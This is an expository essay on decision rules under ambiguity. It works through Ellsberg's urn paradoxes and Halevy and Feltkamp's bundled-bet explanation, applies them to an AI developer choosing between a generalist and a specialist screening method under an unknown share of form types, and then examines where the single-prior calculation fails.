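# Decision rules under ambiguity for AI systems facing unknown input distributions

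## The problem: choosing a policy before the input distribution is known

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options. Decision rules under ambiguity are meant for situations in which nobody can say how probable the outcomes are. Economists and statisticians have argued about such rules since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly using examples of small bets on coloured balls drawn from urns. The developers of an AI system face the same problem when they must fix a policy, meaning a standing way of treating each case, before they know the probabilities with which the cases arise (the input distribution). The choice is difficult because a policy that does well on one mix of cases may do badly on another.

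One response is to settle on a single set of probabilities anyway and calculate with it. Another is to keep many sets of probabilities and judge each option by whichever set is worst for it. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this second rule its standard form. Economists have offered both responses as explanations of the same puzzle about urns, so the discussion starts with that puzzle, after a few definitions.

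### Risk, ambiguity and expected utility

A person faces risk when she doesn't know what will happen but knows the probabilities, as with a fair die, and ambiguity when she doesn't know the probabilities either. Ambiguity is common outside games of chance. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) gives the example of a 70-year-old man who smokes, has high cholesterol, and wants to know his chance of developing heart disease within ten years. In May 2010, five online calculators given the same readings returned 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%. For a woman with the same readings, the estimates ranged from 11% to 27%. The estimates differ because the calculators' makers chose different variables, databases and estimation methods, and the man has no obvious way to tell which makers chose well.

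The older literature often credits this distinction to Frank Knight, who separated "risk" from "uncertainty" in 1921. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, warn against reading too much into that. Knight used the terms for the presence or absence of objective probabilities, which can be deduced or measured. He thought that people without such probabilities would still form estimates and act on them.

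An estimate of that kind, if it covers all the possibilities and someone holds it before any data come in, is a prior: a probability distribution over the possibilities. Given a prior, the usual advice is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

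EU(option) = Σ (probability of outcome) × (utility of outcome)

Utility need not be proportional to money. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her winnings in dollars. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has an average payoff of $50, but its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as the utility of a certain $25. She would prefer a sure $50, or even a sure $30, to the toss. She is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. In expected utility theory, risk aversion is equivalent to having a concave utility function, in which each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before.

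Ambiguity aversion is a preference for a bet with known odds over an otherwise similar bet with unknown odds. The standard theory, often called Bayesian, does not represent this preference separately. In *Decision under Uncertainty*, Hill (2018) divides the theory into a thesis about belief and a thesis about choice. The first is that a rational person's beliefs assign one number to every event, and that these numbers obey the laws of probability. The second is that she picks the option with the highest expected utility given those beliefs. Someone might accept either thesis and doubt the other. The urn problems challenge the combination of the two.

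### Ellsberg's two problems

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a set of axioms about preferences. Anyone whose choices satisfy them behaves as if she held a single prior and maximised expected utility under it, even if she has never thought about probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described two situations in which many sensible people make choices that violate these axioms.

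In the first there are two urns. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn holds 100 balls, red and black, in a ratio about which the player has no information at all; there may be no red balls or a hundred. Someone will draw one ball, once, and a winning bet pays $100. Asked to bet within either urn, most people do not care whether they back red or black. Asked to choose between urns, most prefer red from the known urn to red from the unknown one, and also prefer black from the known urn to black from the unknown one. Let r be the player's probability for red from the unknown urn. Her two preferences require

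- known red over unknown red: ½ > r
- known black over unknown black: ½ > 1 − r, and so r > ½

No number r does both.

Making the player risk-averse does not help. Every bet here pays either $100 or nothing, so its expected utility depends only on the chance of winning, however curved her utility function is. Giving her doubts about the unknown urn does not help either. Suppose she regards all 101 possible mixes as equally likely. Her probability of red on a single draw is the average over those mixes, which is ½, the same as if she had counted 50 balls of each color. As Hill observes, a Bayesian can represent the difference in evidence between the two urns, but that difference has no bearing on what she should choose.

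The second problem needs only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Again someone draws one ball. The player compares A with B, and then C with D:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

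The frequent pattern is A over B and D over C. In terms of probabilities:

- A over B: P(red) > P(black)
- D over C: P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red)

The contradiction is as direct as before, and here it is easier to see which axiom is violated. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D. If we ignore the yellow column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Savage's sure-thing principle holds that an outcome on which two options agree should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who chooses A over B should choose C over D.

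People who depart from it explain that they prefer bets whose odds they know. As Machina and Siniscalchi describe the choices, A wins with probability exactly 1/3, while B's chance is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. D wins with probability exactly 2/3, while C's chance is anywhere from 1/3 to 1. The midpoint of each range equals the known probability of the alternative bet, and nothing suggests that the true chance is above or below that midpoint, but people still choose A and D.

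Ellsberg put his questions to colleagues under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". He was interested in whether they would retract choices that violated the axioms. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu did not violate them. Others did, and stood by their choices after having the conflict explained and reflecting on it. Savage himself was in this group when Ellsberg last tested him. These responses are weak evidence about how people in general behave, but they do count against the idea that the violations are only mistakes.

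Two further details suggest that the preference for the known urn is more than a way of breaking ties. Many of Ellsberg's subjects still preferred to bet on red from the known urn after he cut its share of red to 49 in 100, so they accepted a slightly lower chance of winning in order to know the odds. Letting them first draw two balls from the unknown urn, one red and one black, made them only somewhat less reluctant to bet on it. Ellsberg also did not let the player choose both the urn and the colour freely. If she could, she might toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back in the unknown urn, and would then win with probability ½ whatever the mix.

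Looking only at the worst possible outcome does not explain the choices either, because every bet can pay $0 and a person using that rule would be indifferent among them. The bets differ in the range of probabilities that the player's information leaves open. In the three-colour urn, she knows that the probability of red is 1/3, but the distribution over red, black and yellow could be any (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) with λ between 0 and 2/3. Ellsberg placed ambiguity here, between complete ignorance and known odds. He also allowed it causes other than a missing count of balls. Plentiful evidence can still leave a person unsure if it is unreliable or if the experts conflict, as with the heart-disease calculators.

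### A hundred forms

Now take a case with no urn in it. An AI system will screen 100 forms. An unknown share p of them is of type X and the rest are of type Y, and the system cannot tell the types apart, so that any form it picks up is of type X with probability p. Its developers have two methods to choose from. Method G, a generalist, gives the right answer on 60% of forms of either type. Method S, a specialist, is right on 95% of type X and 40% of type Y. The success rate of S is therefore

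0.95p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 + 0.55p

which equals the 0.60 of G when p = 0.20/0.55, or about 0.364. The developers know that p lies between 0.2 and 0.9, and they know nothing else about it.

| Share of type X | Average number right under G | Average number right under S |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 60 | 51 |
| p = 0.364 | 60 | 60 |
| p = 0.9 | 60 | 89.5 |

The choice is difficult because the range from 0.2 to 0.9 includes 0.364, the point at which the two policies perform equally well. Depending on the true value, S may produce up to 9 fewer correct forms per hundred than the alternative, or up to 29.5 more. Most of the range lies on the side that favours S, but the developers could conclude from this that S is probably better only if they also assumed that equal stretches of the range were about equally probable. Their information does not include that assumption.

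This choice closely matches Ellsberg's urns. The share p is the unknown composition, G is a bet on the known urn, since its odds are 60% whatever the forms turn out to be, and S is a bet on the unknown one. The main difference is that Ellsberg's player bets on one ball, whereas a developer who adopts S in effect places a hundred bets on the same urn with a single decision. Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, argue that ordinary decisions are often like this, and give the example of buying a used car. The buyer cares about the total repair bill for the first year. How likely each component is to fail depends on the state of the car, which she does not know, and buying the car exposes her to all of these risks at once. Such bets are correlated, meaning that their results tend to rise and fall together because they depend on the same unknown distribution.

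One caution about the parallel. A developer who prefers G to S has not yet done anything that a single prior cannot accommodate, because she may simply expect p to be low. Ellsberg's contradictions come from pairs of choices. To complete the parallel, imagine a third method T that reverses the specialist's strengths, being right on 40% of type X and 95% of type Y, with a success rate of 0.95 − 0.55p. Let m be the average value of p under her prior, and let her screen just one form:

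- G over S: 0.60 > 0.40 + 0.55m, and so m < 0.364
- G over T: 0.60 > 0.95 − 0.55m, and so m > 0.636

A developer who turns down both specialists for a single form is making Ellsberg's choice. Turning down only S doesn't show this, because the developer may be a Bayesian who expects forms that don't suit S.

### What a rule has to settle

Anyone who wants to recommend G or S must decide what to believe about p. A prior that stays within the known range can favour either method. If its average is 0.3, S should get 56.5 forms right on average and G looks better; if its average is 0.6, S should get 73 and S looks better. Savage's axioms do not determine which of these priors to use. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that the axioms may convince a person that she ought to have a probability without helping her choose one, so a weighty decision can rest on a number she picked more or less arbitrarily.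 She could instead keep every prior that her information allows, but she then needs a way to choose a method when the priors disagree.

The better choice between G and S may depend on how the results on separate forms combine, even though each policy's success rate stays the same. Halevy and Feltkamp add up the player's winnings from all the draws and then apply her utility function to the sum. That suits a firm that earns a fee for each correct form and cares about the total. It is less suited to a screening service whose client will cancel the contract if fewer than 55 forms are correct, because the fifty-fifth correct form then matters far more than the ninetieth. And if each form decides one applicant's case, a good result for one applicant may not make up for a mistake about another.

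The outcome also depends on whether p stays fixed. Suppose p is either 0.2 or 0.9 with equal probability. If one value holds for the whole batch, S will get roughly 51 or roughly 90 forms right, and rarely a number near the average of 70. If instead each form comes from a fresh source, with p drawn anew each time, the highs and lows mostly cancel and the total will usually fall within ten of 70. Although a fixed p makes the total less predictable, it means the early forms carry information about the later ones, provided that somebody tells the system which answers were right. If p drifts, that information becomes outdated. And if the people who submit the forms can find out which method the system uses, p may change in response to the choice of method.

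## How to evaluate a policy with one prior when its bets share an unknown distribution

A shared p makes the total for a batch less predictable without changing its average, so a risk-averse developer has reason to care whether p is shared, even if she holds a single prior. Halevy and Feltkamp use this fact to explain Ellsberg's choices without giving up Bayesian beliefs or expected utility. They change his problem only by making each bet cover more than one ball.

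### Two draws instead of one

The player picks an urn and a colour. Someone then draws two balls from that urn with replacement and pays her $100 for each ball of her colour. She cannot change her colour between draws. In the known urn, each draw wins with probability ½, regardless of the other draw.

For the unknown urn she needs a prior over p, the share of red balls. Suppose it is uniform, so that every share is equally likely. For a given p, two bets on red both win with probability p² and both lose with probability (1 − p)². Averaged over the prior, each of these probabilities is 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one win and one loss.

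| Total payoff | Known urn | Unknown urn, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $200 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

(Counting the 101 possible mixes one by one gives 33.5%, 33% and 33.5%. The thirds come from treating p as continuous.)

Both bets pay $100 on average, and each draw from the unknown urn wins with probability 1/2. But the two draws from that urn are correlated. A red first ball is evidence that the urn has many red balls, so it raises the probability of red on the second draw from 1/2 to 2/3.

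The unknown urn's payoffs are a mean-preserving spread of the known urn's, which means that we can turn the known urn's distribution into the unknown urn's by moving probability from the middle to the two ends without changing the average. Here we take 1/6 from $100 and give 1/12 each to $0 and $200. *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) proves that three definitions of one gamble being riskier than another with the same average are equivalent: a series of such spreads leads from the safer gamble to the riskier one, the riskier one has the same distribution as the safer one plus noise that averages zero whatever the safer one pays, and everyone with a concave utility function prefers the safer one. Higher variance alone does not guarantee this preference.

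In this case, the noise is a fair double-or-nothing toss. If a player with the known urn must, with probability 1/3, risk her winnings on this toss whenever they total $100, her payoffs have exactly the unknown urn's distribution. A risk-averse player does not want to be forced to take the toss, so she prefers the known urn.

With the square-root utility used earlier, the known urn is worth ½ × 10 + ¼ × 14.14 = 8.54 and the unknown urn ⅓ × 10 + ⅓ × 14.14 = 8.05. The values are the same if she bets on black. She therefore prefers known red to unknown red and known black to unknown black, which is Ellsberg's pattern, even though she assigns red from the unknown urn a probability of ½ throughout. Risk aversion could not produce this pattern with a single bet, but with two bets the correlation between the wins also matters. A risk-neutral player would be indifferent between the urns, and a player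 who enjoys risk would choose the unknown one.

The same holds for any prior that treats red and black symmetrically and allows more than one mix, not just a uniform one. The average of p² is then ¼ + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of p under the prior, so probability moves from the $100 payoff to the lowest and highest payoffs. Halevy and Feltkamp show that this also happens when the two balls come from different unknown urns whose shares of red are positively correlated.

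### From two draws to a hundred

Let r be the number of draws. With the known urn, the number of wins follows the binomial distribution, which concentrates around r/2. With the unknown urn and a uniform prior, every number of wins from 0 to r has the same probability, 1/(r + 1). Halevy and Feltkamp get this by integrating the binomial formula over p, but it can also be shown without calculus. Suppose r + 1 points are placed at random on a line from 0 to 1. Let p be the position of one point, chosen in advance, and count each of the other r points as a win if it lands to the left of p. Each does so with probability p, the same probability that a draw from the urn wins. Because all the points are placed in the same way, the chosen point is equally likely to be in any position from left to right, so the number of wins is equally likely to be any number from 0 to r.

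The variance has a formula that works for any prior. Write m for the average of p under the prior, V for its variance, and N for the number of wins. If p were known, N would average rp and have variance rp(1 − p). The overall variance is the average of this variance plus the variance of the average:

- average of rp(1 − p) = r(m − m² − V) = rm(1 − m) − rV
- variance of rp = r²V
- Var(N) = rm(1 − m) + r(r − 1)V

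When m = ½, this is r/4 + r(r − 1)V. The first term comes from ordinary luck, which is also present with the known urn. The second arises because all the draws depend on the same unknown p, so each of the r(r − 1) ordered pairs of draws contributes V. For a uniform prior, V = 1/12.

| Draws | Variance of wins, known urn | Variance of wins, unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
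| 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 25 | 850 |

With one draw, the chance of winning is the same for both urns. Over a hundred draws, both average 50 wins, but the standard deviation is 5 for the known urn and 29 for the unknown one. The chance of fewer than 30 wins is below 2 in 100,000 for the known urn and about 30% for the unknown one.

The idea is older than Halevy and Feltkamp's paper, as they acknowledge. Gordon Hazen showed in 1992 that a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility will avoid the unknown urn if she is setting a policy for more than one repetition. Schneeweiss (1999), in *Resolving the Ellsberg Paradox by Assuming that People Evaluate Repetitive Sampling*, considered the average gain per draw as the number of repetitions grows without limit. Dividing the total gain by r divides its variance by r². The variance of the average is therefore 1/(4r) for the known urn, which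 shrinks to zero. For the unknown urn it shrinks only to V, because averaging over more draws doesn't remove the risk that comes from not knowing the urn's composition.

Schneeweiss used the quadratic utility function u(x) = (1 + a)x − ax², where x is the average gain as a share of the prize and a, between 0 and 1, measures risk aversion. In the limit, the known urn is worth ½ + a/4 and the unknown urn ½ + a/4 − aV, so ambiguity lowers the value by aV. His calculation also covers the urn with three colours, where V is now the variance of black's share of the 60 black and yellow balls and the prior treats those two colours alike. The bet on red is then worth 1/3 + 2a/9, and the bet on black is worth 4aV/9 less. The bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3 + 2a/9, and the bet on red or yellow is worth 4aV/9 less. A person with these values makes the pair of choices that Savage's sure-thing principle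 would forbid for a single draw. She does not violate the principle, because here it applies to her plans for the whole series of draws, and the payoff on yellow does not cancel when she compares those plans.

His example from business shows how the number of repetitions can change a choice. An investor can buy into an old firm, whose yearly profit varies around a known average, or a new firm, whose profit will be nearly the same every year but at a level nobody knows yet. Both have the same expected profit. The standard deviation is 10 for the old firm's yearly profit and 6 for the investor's belief about the new firm's level, so the new firm is safer for a single year. Over n years, the standard deviation of the old firm's average profit falls to 10/√n, while the new firm's stays at about 6, so the old firm is safer if she invests for three years or more. An investor who chooses the old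 firm for this reason is acting on risk aversion over a long holding period, though she may appear to be avoiding ambiguity.

### The theorem and the condition it needs

Halevy and Feltkamp asked how far the argument extends beyond urns. Their general model has a set of possible states (for the urn, the possible mixes), and an option assigns a lottery to each state. Bundling an option means drawing from its lottery twice in the same state and adding the payoffs.

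Their theorem concerns two options f and g, such as betting on red and betting on black in the unknown urn. It applies when, in every state where their lotteries differ, one lottery dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum of money and a better chance of reaching some sum. The urn meets this condition because betting on red is better if there are 70 red balls and worse if there are 30. The theorem implies that a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between bundled f and bundled g will strictly prefer a bundle of mixtures, in which a chance device picks f or g separately for each draw. Picking red or black with a fair coin is equivalent to betting on the known urn. In 1989 David Schmeidler had defined ambiguity aversion as this preference for mixtures.

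The idea of the proof is to sort the two draws by where they come from. Say the device picks f with probability α. Both draws may come from f, or both from g, and in those cases the player is on average no better or worse off than with a plain bundle, because she values the two bundles equally. With probability 2α(1 − α) one draw comes from each. Take a state in which f is the better lottery because it shifts probability w from a low payoff a to a higher payoff b. Comparing the mixed pair with the average of an f pair and a g pair, and multiplying by the chance of a mixed pair, gives a gain in that state of

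α(1 − α) w² [2u(a + b) − u(2a) − u(2b)]

The bracket is positive for any strictly concave u because a + b lies halfway between 2a and 2b. Since w is squared, the gain is positive whichever option is better in that state, so losses in some states cannot cancel gains in others. The full proof breaks every case of dominance into small upward shifts of this kind and shows that each combination works the same way.

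In the urn, a is $0, b is $100 and w is 2p − 1, whose square averages 4V under a symmetric prior. The player's gain with a fair coin is therefore V × [2u(100) − u(0) − u(200)]. For the uniform prior and square-root utility, this is 1/12 × 5.86 = 0.49, which matches the difference between 8.54 and 8.05 found above. The player's dislike of the unknown urn is her uncertainty about the mix, measured by V, multiplied by the curvature of her utility, measured by the term in brackets.

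The theorem's condition on dominance matters, as an example from Halevy and Feltkamp shows. There are two equally likely states. Option f pays 2 or 3 with equal chances in one state and 1 or 4 in the other, while g does the reverse. In each state the two lotteries have the same average and differ only in variability, so neither dominates the other. For one utility function that flattens out at a total of 5, a bundle of two draws from f is worth 3.69 and a pair with one draw from each option is worth 3.63, so the player does not want to mix, although she is risk-averse. For other concave functions she does. The theorem may therefore not apply to two policies that differ in reliability when neither is clearly better in any given environment.

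### How much a player would pay to avoid the unknown urn

A corollary extends the result to a player who is unsure whether she faces a single draw or a bundle. She is indifferent between the urns if the draw is single and strictly prefers the known urn if it is bundled. She therefore chooses the known urn whenever a bundle has any positive probability.

The corollary only breaks a tie, though. Reducing the number of red balls in the known urn shows how strong the preference can be. With two draws and 42 red balls out of 100, a bet on red from the known urn pays nothing with probability 33.6%, $100 with probability 48.7% and $200 with probability 17.6%. The unknown urn has a slightly lower chance of paying nothing and almost twice the chance of paying $200, so anyone who prefers more money to less will choose it, however risk-averse she is. Under the uniform prior, a known urn with fewer than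 43 red balls is therefore never the better choice, and the most a player could give up to avoid ambiguity is 8 percentage points of winning probability, or $16 from an average of $100. Halevy and Feltkamp put the corresponding figure at 29 balls if the prior must be symmetric but can otherwise take any form, the extreme case being an urn that is either all red or all black.

These bounds hold for two draws and become much looser as draws are added. With r draws, the unknown urn pays nothing with probability 1/(r + 1), whereas for a known urn that probability falls exponentially with r. A player who is very afraid of winning nothing could therefore accept a known urn with somewhat more than 20 red balls instead of the unknown urn for ten draws, or one with 5 red balls for a hundred draws.

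Ordinary risk aversion gives a smaller premium. If two draws are certain, the player with square-root utility prefers the known urn even when it has only 47 red balls, which fits Ellsberg's finding that many people accepted 49. If she is unsure whether there will be a second draw, she has to weigh the known urn's lower chance of winning a single draw against its advantage when there are two. At 49 red balls, she chooses the known urn only if she thinks a second draw is more than 22% likely. A faint suspicion of a second draw is enough to explain why people prefer known odds when the chances are equal, but not why they accept a lower chance of winning to get them.

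Ellsberg's players were betting on only one ball. Halevy and Feltkamp suggest that people follow rules that work well in common situations, where one decision usually carries several related risks, and apply the same rules to an unusual single draw. Schneeweiss admits that this explanation replaces one irrationality with another, because his player does not understand that there will be only one draw. The argument therefore needs laboratory evidence if it is to explain behaviour. Experiments could test whether people are also averse to an urn whose mix comes from a lottery with published odds, because the calculation treats such an urn exactly like an unknown one for which the player's prior has the same odds. A developer who actually has a hundred bets on one p can use the calculation without assuming that people misapply their habits.

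### The verdict on the forms

A Bayesian developer of the screening system needs a prior over the known range of p, the share of type X. Suppose it is uniform from 0.2 to 0.9. The success rate of S, 0.40 + 0.55p, is then uniform between 51% and 89.5% and averages 70.25%, while the success rate of G is fixed at 60%.

If every correct form is worth the same, only the averages count, and S wins by 70.25 to 60. The variance of the total does not matter to this developer, although it is large. By the formula above, with the success rate in place of p, it is

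100 × 0.7025 × 0.2975 + 9,900 × 0.01235 = 20.9 + 122.3 = 143.2

compared with 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 for G. Nearly all of the variance of S comes from the shared p.

Now suppose the client will withdraw the service if fewer than 50 forms are right, and the developer cares only about preventing this. With G, the probability of fewer than 50 correct forms is 1.7%, from bad luck alone. With S, the probability depends on p. It is 38% if p is 0.2, equals G's at p = 0.364, and soon becomes negligible at higher values. Averaged over the prior, the probability for S is 3.4%. G is now the better choice, although the developer has the same beliefs as before and still maximises expected utility.

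| | G | S, one p for the whole batch | S, new p for each form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number right | 60 | 70.25 | 70.25 |
| Variance of number right | 24 | 143.2 | 20.9 |
| Chance of fewer than 50 right | 1.7% | 3.4% | 0.0007% |
| Chance of fewer than 55 right | 13.1% | 10.8% | 0.04% |

Whether to choose G depends on the client's cut-off for a bad batch. With this prior, G is safer for any cut-off from 50 to 53, and S is safer from 54 to 60. At 55, for example, S is safer even with a shared p, because G averages only 60 and falls below 55 fairly often by chance. A developer who knows only that the client wants to avoid bad batches can't tell which method to use.

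Milder kinds of caution do not favour G. If the developer's utility function is −e^(−cN), where N is the number of correct forms and a larger c means more risk aversion, she prefers G only when c is above about 0.25. With a c that high, she would rather have three extra correct forms for certain than an even chance of a million extra or none, and few clients have preferences like that about screening results. The extra 10.25 forms that S gets right on average outweigh its variability for almost anyone whose payoff does not drop sharply below some number of correct forms.

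If G instead had the same average as S, and was right on 70.25% of all forms, it would be better than S for every risk-averse developer. When utility is a concave function of the total, the expected utility of a batch is a concave function of the success rate, so uncertainty about the rate lowers expected utility. Halevy and Feltkamp write out this function for two draws. The later smooth ambiguity model puts a function of this kind directly into a person's preferences instead of deriving it from the number of bets.

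The case for G also disappears if each form has its own p, drawn from the same prior. Under S, each form is right with probability 70.25%, independently of the others, so the total is binomial. The r(r − 1) term drops out of the variance, and the chance of fewer than 50 correct forms falls to about 7 in a million, which makes S safer than G as well as better on average.

A developer may not know which of these descriptions is true. If she assigns probability β to one p governing the whole batch, the chance of losing the client is roughly 3.4% × β under S and 1.7% under G, so G is safer only if β is above about 0.49. In Ellsberg's problem, any positive β was enough to break the tie between the urns on a single draw. Here S is better on a single form, so β must be large enough to outweigh that advantage. These comparisons also assume that the developer uses one method for the whole batch and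 doesn't learn from the early forms.

### What an AI system's forecasts have to include

Two developers could agree that S will get any given form right with probability 70.25% and still disagree about the danger of a bad batch by a factor of almost five thousand. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), a paper on how to judge the predictions of learning systems, gives a simple example of such a disagreement. One agent believes that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on every toss, independently of the others. Another believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Before any toss, both agents give each toss a 1/3 probability of tails, so a test that scores only these single-toss predictions cannot distinguish them. But the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, and the second gives it 1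 in 3. To apply the single-prior rule to a batch, the developers need a system's beliefs about whole runs of cases, which well-calibrated confidence on individual cases does not provide.

Some researchers in AI planning apply the same approach to tasks with many steps. They usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, in which an action taken in one state leads to other states with certain probabilities. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats those probabilities as random when they are unknown, and judges a policy by applying a risk measure to its total return. A risk measure is a rule that turns a range of possible results into a single number. Planners normally solve such problems by dynamic programming, which builds the best plan out of solutions to smaller problems, but the paper shows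 that this works only for some risk measures. It identifies all the measures that work among those that depend only on the distribution of the return.

This kind of caution biases the estimated value of a policy downwards. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the size of the bias when there is a lot of data. The bias grows with the agent's risk aversion and shrinks as observations accumulate. The variance formula helps explain why it shrinks. V measures uncertainty about p, and if p stays fixed, V becomes small once the system has seen enough correct answers.

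## Where the single-prior calculation fails

Halevy and Feltkamp's player avoids the unknown urn because she is risk-averse, makes several bets on it, has to back one colour throughout, and cannot react to what she sees. If we drop any one of these conditions, her aversion to the unknown urn disappears or turns into a preference for it. Every result also depends on her prior, which may be wrong.

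### When every win is worth the same

With two draws, the player's dislike of the unknown urn equals V × [2u(100) − u(0) − u(200)], which is zero if every dollar adds the same utility. A system that scores one point per correct answer and maximises its expected score therefore has no reason to avoid an unknown distribution, whether it faces one case or a million.

The effect is also tiny for most people once we count their other money. The square-root utility used earlier applies to the winnings alone, as if the player owned nothing else. Under that assumption, two draws from the known urn are worth about $8 more than two draws from the unknown one. If her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, and she has $50,000 in the bank, the difference is 1.7 cents. Over a hundred draws, the difference grows to about $75, on average winnings of $5,000.

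A Bayesian can reply that indifference is the right answer here. If only the number of correct answers matters, a person gains nothing by paying to avoid ambiguity. Caution is justified only by how the total will be used, as with the client who leaves after a bad batch. A developer who wants a cautious system under this rule must therefore include the client's cut-off in the system's objective.

### A single bet

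When the player knows there will be only one draw, no second result can correlate with the first, so her risk aversion makes no difference. Halevy and Feltkamp reply that people apply a rule they learned from bundled bets, an argument that draws on work by Ronald Heiner and Robert Aumann. Heiner argued that people who cannot reliably find the best option in every situation may do better with a few simple rules that usually work. Aumann's example was the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and, if the other refuses, both get nothing. Refusing a low offer loses money in a single game but builds a useful reputation in repeated dealings, and people refuse low offers even in single games.

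This explains the choice better than it justifies it. Halevy and Feltkamp show that avoiding the unknown urn is rational for bundled bets, but not that a person with limited abilities should follow the same rule for all bets. They allow that applying it to a single draw may be "just irrational". A general rule is useful when it saves checking each case, but Ellsberg's player has nothing to check, because the experimenter has told her that there is one draw. The rule costs her nothing if the odds are equal, but $1 on average if the known urn has 49 red balls. An unexamined habit also does not explain well why some of Ellsberg's colleagues stood by their choices after thinking the conflict over.

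She could say that she doesn't quite believe the experimenter, but a slight suspicion that there will be a second draw justifies only a tiny premium. With square-root utility and a 1% chance of a second draw, the premium is a twentieth of one ball.

There is some evidence that people distinguish single from repeated bets. Liu and Colman (2009) found that people chose ambiguous options more often when the choice would be repeated many times than when it was made once. According to a later description by other researchers, each round used a newly filled urn, so the results were uncorrelated and high and low results could offset each other. The single-prior calculation predicts a shift in this direction when p is drawn anew each time, and people who used one rule for every bet would not have shown it. An AI system has even less need to use one rule for every bet if its developers can tell it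 how many cases its policy will cover.

### Giving value to the chance itself

A single prior can produce Ellsberg's choices on a single draw if the player cares about her chance of winning as well as the prize. Richard Bradley (2015) proposes in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* that chances can have diminishing value, as money does, so going from no chance to a one-third chance is worth more than going from two-thirds to certainty.

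He shrinks the urn with three colours to three balls. One is red, and the other two are both black, both yellow, or one of each. The player thinks these three cases equally likely. Each bet gives her a chance of winning $100 that depends on the case:

| Bet | Two black | One of each | Two yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B: black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C: red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
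| D: black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Let U(x) be the value to her of having a chance x. If she maximises the expected value of U, then

- A over B requires U(1/3) − U(0) > U(2/3) − U(1/3)
- D over C requires U(2/3) − U(1/3) > U(1) − U(2/3)

Any strictly concave U satisfies both. If U is the square root of the chance, for example, A is worth 0.577 and B 0.465, while D is worth 0.816 and C 0.798.

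The sure-thing principle still holds because the outcomes now include the player's chances of winning as well as sums of money. If she bets on black and the ball is yellow, she wins nothing, and if the urn has two yellow balls, she never had a chance of winning. A bet on red would also have lost, but it would have given her a one-third chance. The two bets therefore differ even when both lose. The theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which a chance x of a prize is worth exactly x times the prize, no longer holds. Bradley presents this as a choice between rejecting their theory, rejecting Savage's, and calling Ellsberg's choices irrational. He rejects von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

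Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, discuss this move as a "redefinition strategy". The worry is that almost any choice looks consistent if we may add whatever the person cares about to the description of the outcome. But Bradley's version makes predictions that an experiment could contradict. People who simply dislike missing information should avoid the ambiguous bet equally whether they stand to win or lose $100, whereas people who care about chances may treat chances of losses differently. The evidence Bradley cites is sparse, but it mostly shows people preferring ambiguity for losses. His account also predicts no ambiguity aversion when people bet directly on which mix is in the urn, because the mix then determines the payoff and there is no further chance to value.

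For the screening system, the proposal only helps a developer who values chances in themselves. A client who pays for correct forms has no reason to value a high chance of one in itself. An applicant might value the chance she was given, if she thinks she was owed a fair one whatever the result.

### Changing colours between draws

Now return to money and to several draws, and let the player fix a policy of betting on red, black, red, black and so on from the unknown urn. She still sees no results until the end. Over an even number of draws r, half of her bets win with probability p and half with probability 1 − p, so she averages r/2 wins whatever p is. A bet on either colour has variance p(1 − p), and the draws are independent once p is fixed, so

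- variance of wins for a given p = r·p(1 − p)
- variance of the average across values of p = 0
- Var(N) = r × (average of p(1 − p)) = r(¼ − V) for a symmetric prior

With a uniform prior, V is 1/12 and the variance is r/6. For the known urn it is r/4. Uncertainty about p, which added r(r − 1)V to the variance when she backed one colour, now subtracts rV. The change is already visible with two draws:

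| Total payoff | Known urn | Unknown urn, one colour | Unknown urn, one bet on each colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $200 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Value with square-root utility | 8.54 | 8.05 | 9.02 |

Halevy and Feltkamp acknowledge in a footnote that every risk-averse player prefers the alternating policy to bets on the known urn. She doesn't need a prior to see this, because the variance p(1 − p) is at most ¼ for every p. The more lopsided the urn, the less her total varies, and if all the balls are red, she wins exactly half of her bets.

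The same trick works on the forms if the third method T exists, the one that reverses the specialist's strengths. Suppose the developers give 50 forms to S and 50 to T. The average success rate is then

½(0.40 + 0.55p) + ½(0.95 − 0.55p) = 0.675

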